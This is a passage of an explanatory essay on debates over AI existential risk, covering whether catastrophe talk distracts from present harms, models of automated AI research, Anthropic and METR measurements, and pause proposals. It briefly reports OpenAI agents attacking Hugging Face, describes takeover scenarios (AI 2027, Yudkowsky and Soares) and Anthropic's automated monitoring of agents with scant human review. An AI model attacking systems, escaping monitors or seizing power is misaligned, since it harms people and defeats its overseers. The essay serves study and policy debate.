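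This is a fair criticism of much of the academic literature, but the review left out books, blog posts and preprints, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Christiano's essays. Bareis and colleagues also argue that attention is limited, so resources spent on one possible future are lost to other problems. They studied the reasoning in papers rather than budgets or news coverage, so they assumed this displacement instead of measuring it. They also, oddly, credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring existential risk into American policymaking, although they describe him as an accelerationist, someone who wants technology to develop faster.

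In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) calls the existential-risk thesis an "ideological distraction" from surveillance and concentrated computing power. He separates risks people can already observe, such as job losses and bias, from speculative ones, such as a misaligned superintelligence. He argues that confusing the two directs money and political attention to rules nobody can yet design, lets dominant companies pose as the only credible guardians of safety, and leads the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

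El Louadi's evidence for the first effect is weak. He cites total spending on AI research and development, which by his figures rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, but that money mostly pays for building AI, not preventing extinction. All the grants and government budgets for AI safety mentioned earlier, added up over a decade, come to less than one percent of the projected $250 billion. His second category also became outdated quickly. In November 2025 he wrote that nobody had observed strategic misalignment, but eight months later OpenAI's agents, though far from superintelligent, attacked Hugging Face.

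### A small chance of an enormous loss

The philosopher Huw Price, who had helped found a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, replied to the *Nature* editorial. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argued that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. For a technology that might kill everyone, he suggested a very rough upper limit of about one in ten million, the chance of a serious accident on a commercial flight. With eight billion people alive, even that risk would mean an expected loss of 800 lives.

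On Price's view, critics can't dismiss extinction just by calling it speculative. They would have to be almost certain that it won't happen. The obvious objection is that anyone could then demand attention by imagining a large enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But Bareis and colleagues distrust these numbers, so the two sides still disagree about whose estimates deserve any weight. Price's principle is also only a reason to examine a risk, and doesn't determine how much of a limited budget people should spend on it.

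Price thinks that regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk anyway. The same language model can give worse answers to one group of people and help somebody else break into a computer. A regulator that requires the developer to test the model, disclose how it was made and report incidents can learn about both problems. A developer that must pay for the damage its model causes has a reason to prevent both. Kasirzadeh connects the two kinds of risk more closely with the idea of accumulative risk, in which present harms are part of the path to catastrophe.

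These remedies only partly overlap. A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons doesn't show whether it treats job applicants unfairly, and a rule for the largest models doesn't cover a small face-recognition program that police use. Liability can help a worker who loses a job because of a faulty program, but it does little about a disaster that would bankrupt the developer or leave nobody to sue. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues concede that such trade-offs exist. Removing biased and toxic text from training data, for instance, might reduce discrimination but do nothing about existential risk.

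Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, find little support for the argument that concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge of investment in AI than warnings about extinction. They also point out that executives dominate policy debates in many industries, usually by playing down risks, as tobacco companies did.

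### What the public worries about

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about public attention directly. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks from AI, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were and how large their impact would be, though not every experiment asked all three questions. If reading about existential risks distracts people from immediate harms, the first group should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

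The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on concern about immediate harms was inconsistent. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. This result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2.

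The experiments therefore make a large immediate effect unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes made a more careful claim than the article's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. A reply on LessWrong, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, overstated the result by citing the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

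A rating scale lets people rate every risk as worrying, whereas a front page or a day in parliament has room for only some of them. Reading five headlines is very different from following the news for years. The experiments also can't show how foundations divide their money or how legislators choose which bills to debate.

Warnings about extinction may be too weak to displace more familiar worries. In the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms considerably more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that extinction warnings have not led to sustained public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for advocacy organisations, so they have a practical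 interest in finding messages that work. Even on LessWrong, posts moved somewhat towards tangible risks after ChatGPT's release.

### Who works with whom

Evidence about research effort is less direct. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. They listed 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, then had a language model check the papers that matched at least one keyword, which left 6,442 papers.

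To sort these papers, they divided the number of safety keywords in each by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. They classified a score of 1 as pure safety, 0 as pure ethics and anything in between as mixed. On this measure, 2,874 papers were pure safety, 2,959 pure ethics and only 609 mixed. The method depends heavily on vocabulary, because two papers on the same problem could be put in opposite categories if one uses the word "alignment" and the other "accountability".

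Roytburg and Miller scored authors in the same way and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. They describe these as collaborations between people who work exclusively in one field. But 51 percent of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers were mixed, so the two groups can't be as closed as that description suggests.

The study's other figures suggest that the calculation behind its 83.1 percent figure either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. Among collaborations that involve a safety researcher, 73.5 percent are with another safety researcher, and the corresponding figure for ethics is 68.2 percent. If there were only two groups, every 100 collaborations between them would correspond to about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. Then 491 of 591 collaborations, or 83.1 percent, would stay within a group, which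 matches the reported figure exactly. The separation is still real, since random pairing in such a network would keep only about 51 percent of collaborations within a group.

Roytburg and Miller also stress that the connections between the groups depend on very few people. The best-connected one percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest chains of coauthors between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 53 percent when the researchers shuffled the labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from how scientists generally collaborate.

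Even a deep separation between the fields doesn't show that one displaces the other, because they could draw on different people, and someone who gave up safety research would not then take up work on fairness. The combined number of papers rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, and pure ethics papers slightly outnumbered pure safety papers over the whole period. Ethics research might still have grown faster without a rival for grants and staff. But much of the outside money for safety came from donors who gave because they feared a catastrophe and might otherwise have funded something unrelated to AI. A university appointing a professor of AI safety instead of one in AI ethics would be a clearer case of displacement, but a study of coauthors can't reveal such choices.

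### What governments have done

Swoboda and colleagues give a policy example from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 but vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of his objections was that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. In these cases, concern about catastrophe did not stop politicians from acting on present harms.

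SB 1047 also bears on the claim that talk of extinction serves the companies. The bill would have required safety tests and made developers legally liable, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Critics can reply that a company may welcome the talk and resist the law, since signing a sentence about extinction doesn't bind it to do anything. But that complaint is about companies avoiding regulation, and many people who fear extinction share it.

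Roytburg and Miller think the divide between researchers has also affected advice to governments. They criticise the *International AI Safety Report* for largely neglecting bias and fairness. That criticism is too harsh, because the report has a section on bias and others on jobs, privacy and the environment.

Britain turned its AI institute away from bias, and the European Union delayed its rules for high-risk uses. Both look more like displacement, since work on more dangerous abilities continued. However, British ministers were concerned with security rather than extinction, and the European Commission justified the delay by citing the burden on business and unfinished technical standards.

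## Has AI that does AI research revived the older fear?

Of the fears that critics call speculative, Good's intelligence explosion long had the least evidence behind it, and by about 2021 many researchers had stopped relying on it. It returned to the debate in 2025 and 2026 because language models were doing a growing share of the work at the companies that make them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop about this change. They write that AI is now an integral part of research at the leading companies, and that some observers expect full automation to follow.

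The older fear was about a single machine that rewrites its own code. In the new claim, a laboratory runs many copies of its best model, which write programs, carry out experiments and help train the next model. If that model is better at this work, the one after it may arrive sooner.

### A model of automated research

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen if AI did all the research at an AI company while the number of chips stayed the same. Davidson had by then moved from Open Philanthropy to Forethought, a research organisation. Holding the number of chips fixed sets aside Thorstad's objection about mines and chip factories, and leaves the question of whether better software alone (algorithms, data, training methods and the programs around a model) could keep accelerating AI progress.

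Later that year, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, wrote out a fuller version of the model. Leaving chips aside for a moment, with S for the level of software and L for the amount of research labour, it is

growth rate of S = a·L^λ / S^β

where a is a constant. The exponent λ allows for wasted effort, since two researchers who work side by side partly duplicate each other. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make software improve about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly the easy ideas run out. If it is 0.5, each doubling of software makes further progress about 1.4 times as slow for the same labour.

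Once AI does all the research, doubling the quality of software (S) also doubles the supply of research labour (L). Each doubling of S then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the last, and an infinite series of doublings would take about 15 times as long as the first. If λ is 0.4 instead, each doubling takes about 7 percent longer, and progress slows down.

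Chips complicate this, because researchers need them to test ideas. Davidson and Houlden therefore combine labour with computing power for experiments, and give labour a weight α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and the number of chips is fixed, a hundred times as much thinking counts as only ten times as much research. The factor for each doubling becomes 2^(β−λα), which turns the first case from an explosion into a slowdown:

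| λ | β | α | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 7% shorter | 7 months | 11 months |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 7% longer | 14 months | 42 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15% longer | 20 months | 101 months |

These times assume that the first doubling takes a month. The top row is an explosion and the middle row is not, but the middle row takes only twice as long to reach the first thousandfold gain. Eth and Davidson make a similar point with an example in which the first doubling takes a month and progress then slows steadily. Software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year, which they consider roughly comparable to the current rate of improvement from software and chips together. The systems at the start of that year could already replace AI researchers.

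The formula also assumes that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of chips, though with diminishing returns. If some experiments have no substitute, the shortage caps progress no matter how many AI researchers the company runs. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI researchers could get by with fewer chips by finding bugs before an experiment starts, stopping it as soon as the result is clear, and learning more from small tests. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But nobody knows how much computing power these methods would save overall.

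Training is another bottleneck, because each new model may need months of it. Suppose the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90 percent as long as the one before. However many runs there are, they would take less than 20 months in total. If each took 75 percent as long, the total would be less than eight months. Training time would then delay an explosion without preventing it, but the company would have to use part of each improvement to speed up training instead of making the model stronger.

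### Measuring the returns to research

Eth and Davidson reduce the question to a number, r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. In the fuller model, r equals λα/β. Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything by comparing past software improvements with growth in the number of human researchers.

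The best data come from image recognition between 2012 and 2022, when the efficiency of training doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of research effort. Davidson and Houlden adjust this figure step by step:

| What they allow for | r |
|---|---|
| Starting figure, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after pre-training too | 4 |
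| Chips for experiments stop growing in number | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for algorithms that suit ever larger computers | 1.7 |
| By about 2030, fewer improvements are left to find | 1.2 |

The final figure is only slightly above 1, and each adjustment is partly a guess. For the second row, Davidson and Houlden multiply by 2, a compromise between small experiments with AI, which suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. Using 1.7 gives a final figure of roughly 1.0, the dividing line, while using 2.5 gives about 1.5. They accept that r could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance of acceleration at about 60 percent. Eth and Davidson put the chance of an explosion between 30 and 60 percent.

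Benthall had complained that Bostrom's formula for self-improvement had no units. Davidson and Houlden define one, a doubling of software. Software doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies of a model, or when a gain in ability speeds up AI research as much as twice the copies would. This makes self-improvement something people can measure, though converting a gain in ability into a number of copies still takes a lot of guesswork.

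### An explosion that takes years

Bostrom considered a takeoff of days or weeks plausible, but Davidson and Houlden expect a slower one. They suppose that a company replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This would supply 900 times as much thinking, but some effort would be wasted and chips would be limited, so their middle estimate is that software would improve only eight times as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024.

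They estimate about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would then happen in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten would. They think fitting thirty years into one would require a new kind of AI or an enormous further gain in efficiency. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact figures.

Much of the result comes from the initial speed-up rather than the feedback. The calculation assumes that software has supplied half of recent progress, so if software improved eight times as fast for a year, with no further acceleration, that year would bring four years of overall progress. A sceptic who rejects runaway feedback still has to explain why a huge supply of automated researchers would add so little.

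This argument does not require a discontinuity. Eth and Davidson extrapolate ordinary improvements in software, and Davidson and Houlden also modelled a version in which AI takes over the research gradually. Progress would still be too fast for many safeguards. For example, the European Union's threshold for training compute would go out of date much sooner.

Unlike the arguments of 1965 and 2014, this one concerns systems that people can already test and depends on quantities they can partly measure. If it is right, companies should be able to see an acceleration over months or years in their own records.

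### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their value.

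The company also gives each new model the same test, which is to speed up a program that trains a small AI model as much as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The results show rapid improvement at a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score. They don't mean Anthropic now trains its real models 52 times as fast, since the starting program left a lot of room for improvement.

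Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and had it suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64 percent of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Claude seems to be getting better at noticing mistakes, but good researchers still have better judgement when their work is going well.

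In September the company introduced an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the share of work at this level rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. In more than 90 percent of the work, Claude at least collaborated closely with people. It was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

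Anthropic based the index on internal messages and documents and had its own models rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work, and that no standard method exists. AI's share of the work may also differ from its share of the progress. Suppose people do 100 tasks, and agents then take on 35 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have done. AI would lead 26 percent of the tasks, although people would still do the original 100. Anthropic's staff do use Claude for work of this kind, such as fixing faults that had been left for years.

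### Is the loop closing?

Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI, according to the system card, or test report, that it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. That same month, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

AI can speed up research a good deal without starting an explosion because, as Grace had argued, the feedback is weak while AI does only a small part of the work. Suppose people still do most of it, and doubling the software adds only 20 percent to total research labour. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, and ignoring chips, the extra labour makes research 1.12 times as fast, but ideas become 1.41 times as hard to find. The next doubling therefore takes 27 percent longer unless the company also hires people or buys more chips.

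On 5 November 2026, METR published more detailed evidence in a study based on access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The 95 percent interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and METR gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 to account for other uncertainties. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and did not think growth in computing power explained it.

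These figures are compatible with the system card. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed, it alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than double. At the upper end of METR's interval, AI alone would have more than doubled the speed of progress. This matters because Anthropic's policy since February has set a threshold at AI that fits two years of progress into one.

METR found that Anthropic's researchers still use the models mainly as assistants. This supports a criticism METR had made that spring in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR wrote that Anthropic, in arguing that the risk was low, had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

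The study also gives a reason to distrust what people say about their own productivity. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 of Anthropic's research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. In informal polls in October, some said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. But the measured pace of progress had not quite doubled. People may overestimate the help they get, and bottlenecks limit the gain. If programming takes half the time needed to build a model and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

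METR's estimate has weaknesses. It rests on tests with easily checked answers, which may exaggerate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also covers only one company over one year. One would expect the pace to double early in an intelligence explosion, but a new tool that speeds up research once could have the same effect. To distinguish the two, METR would have to see whether the pace keeps rising as the models improve.

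### From 2027 to normal technology

The best-known forecast of an intelligence explosion is *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four coauthors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company whose AI agents take over more and more of its research during 2027 while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. In one ending, the companies keep racing and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the American company slows down and makes its AI safe, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

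In Davidson and Houlden's summary of the forecast behind the scenario, AI takes about eight months to go from superhuman programming to research far better than any person's, and about five more to become superintelligent in every intellectual field. They give only about a 20 percent chance to anything faster. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario's superhuman programmer appears in March 2027, roughly two years after publication, but at 65 percent of the pace it would take about three years. This is a fairly good result for such an aggressive forecast, but it only tests the forecast for the years before the explosion, when people still do most of the research.

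Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published the main opposing view in the same month. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and ways of working. Similarly, people have to turn a model's abilities into products, and organisations have to learn to use those products, often under rules that limit unproven technology in dangerous settings. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than prepare for a superintelligence.

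The AI Futures Project, which had published *AI 2027*, replied that people were already adopting AI much faster than this. The explosion it expects would also happen inside an AI company, which can use its own models without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt them. This is a good answer to the claim that slow adoption will hold back AI research, but not to the claim that the rest of the world will change slowly. Anthropic accepts part of that second claim in its June essay. Even with AI that improves itself, people would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use, and they couldn't hold elections sooner than a constitution allows.

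Both sides may therefore be right, because a laboratory could make several years of progress in one year while most firms and governments were still learning to use its older models. Later in 2025, the two groups wrote that they agreed on several points. AI had so far been a normal technology, they thought, but very strong AI would not be if it arrived soon. They also thought that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

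Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the older conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but adapted the argument to modern AI. They argue that developers grow a network by training it and can't choose the goals it ends up with. They expect a system much cleverer than people to pursue strange goals of its own and kill everyone in the process, so they call for an international ban on building one. Automated research could produce such a system sooner, but their main argument would be the same if human researchers built it slowly. Evidence against an intelligence explosion therefore affects when they expect the danger more than whether they expect it.

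By September 2026 the concern had wide support inside the industry. That month Hinton and Bengio published a paper with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They don't share Yudkowsky's certainty. The AAAI's panel had been sceptical of an intelligence explosion in 2009, but now people who run leading laboratories were among those warning about automated AI research.

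### Slowing down the loop

In its June essay, Anthropic described three possible futures. Progress might stall, AI might do most of the research while people set its direction, or AI might build its successors without people. Anthropic thought current trends were leading to the second. In the third, small faults in today's models could become more common from one generation to the next while people understood them less and less.

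People already see very little of what the agents do. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked over 20,000, or about one in 47,000. Another system picked out roughly 100,000 records a week for further automatic review, and people looked at about 50 of them. Human supervision therefore depends on the programs that choose those 50, though checking so few may be a sensible use of people's time.

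Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, and that it expected to do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Verification is hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Without it, a company that secretly continued could take the lead. OpenAI took a different position that week, saying that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must decide on the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

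On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked for government regulation and a broader, industry-wide slowdown, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. President Trump called fears about the technology "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Altman and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, argued that companies could pace themselves safely. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta recommended independent evaluators and advisers.

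METR's figures suggest that Anthropic was meanwhile developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. This is consistent with Anthropic's position that stopping alone would mostly let someone else take the lead, but any competitor could make the same argument. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a commercial reason to keep developing AI quickly.

Outside measurement is easier to arrange than a pause. In 2025, Eth and Davidson proposed that companies measure their software progress, disclose it to trusted outsiders, and agree not to exceed some pace, such as five times the recent one, without stronger safeguards. METR's study is an early example of such disclosure, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's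 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. Yet OpenAI had warned in December 2025 that self-improving AI could be dangerous if researchers did not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).
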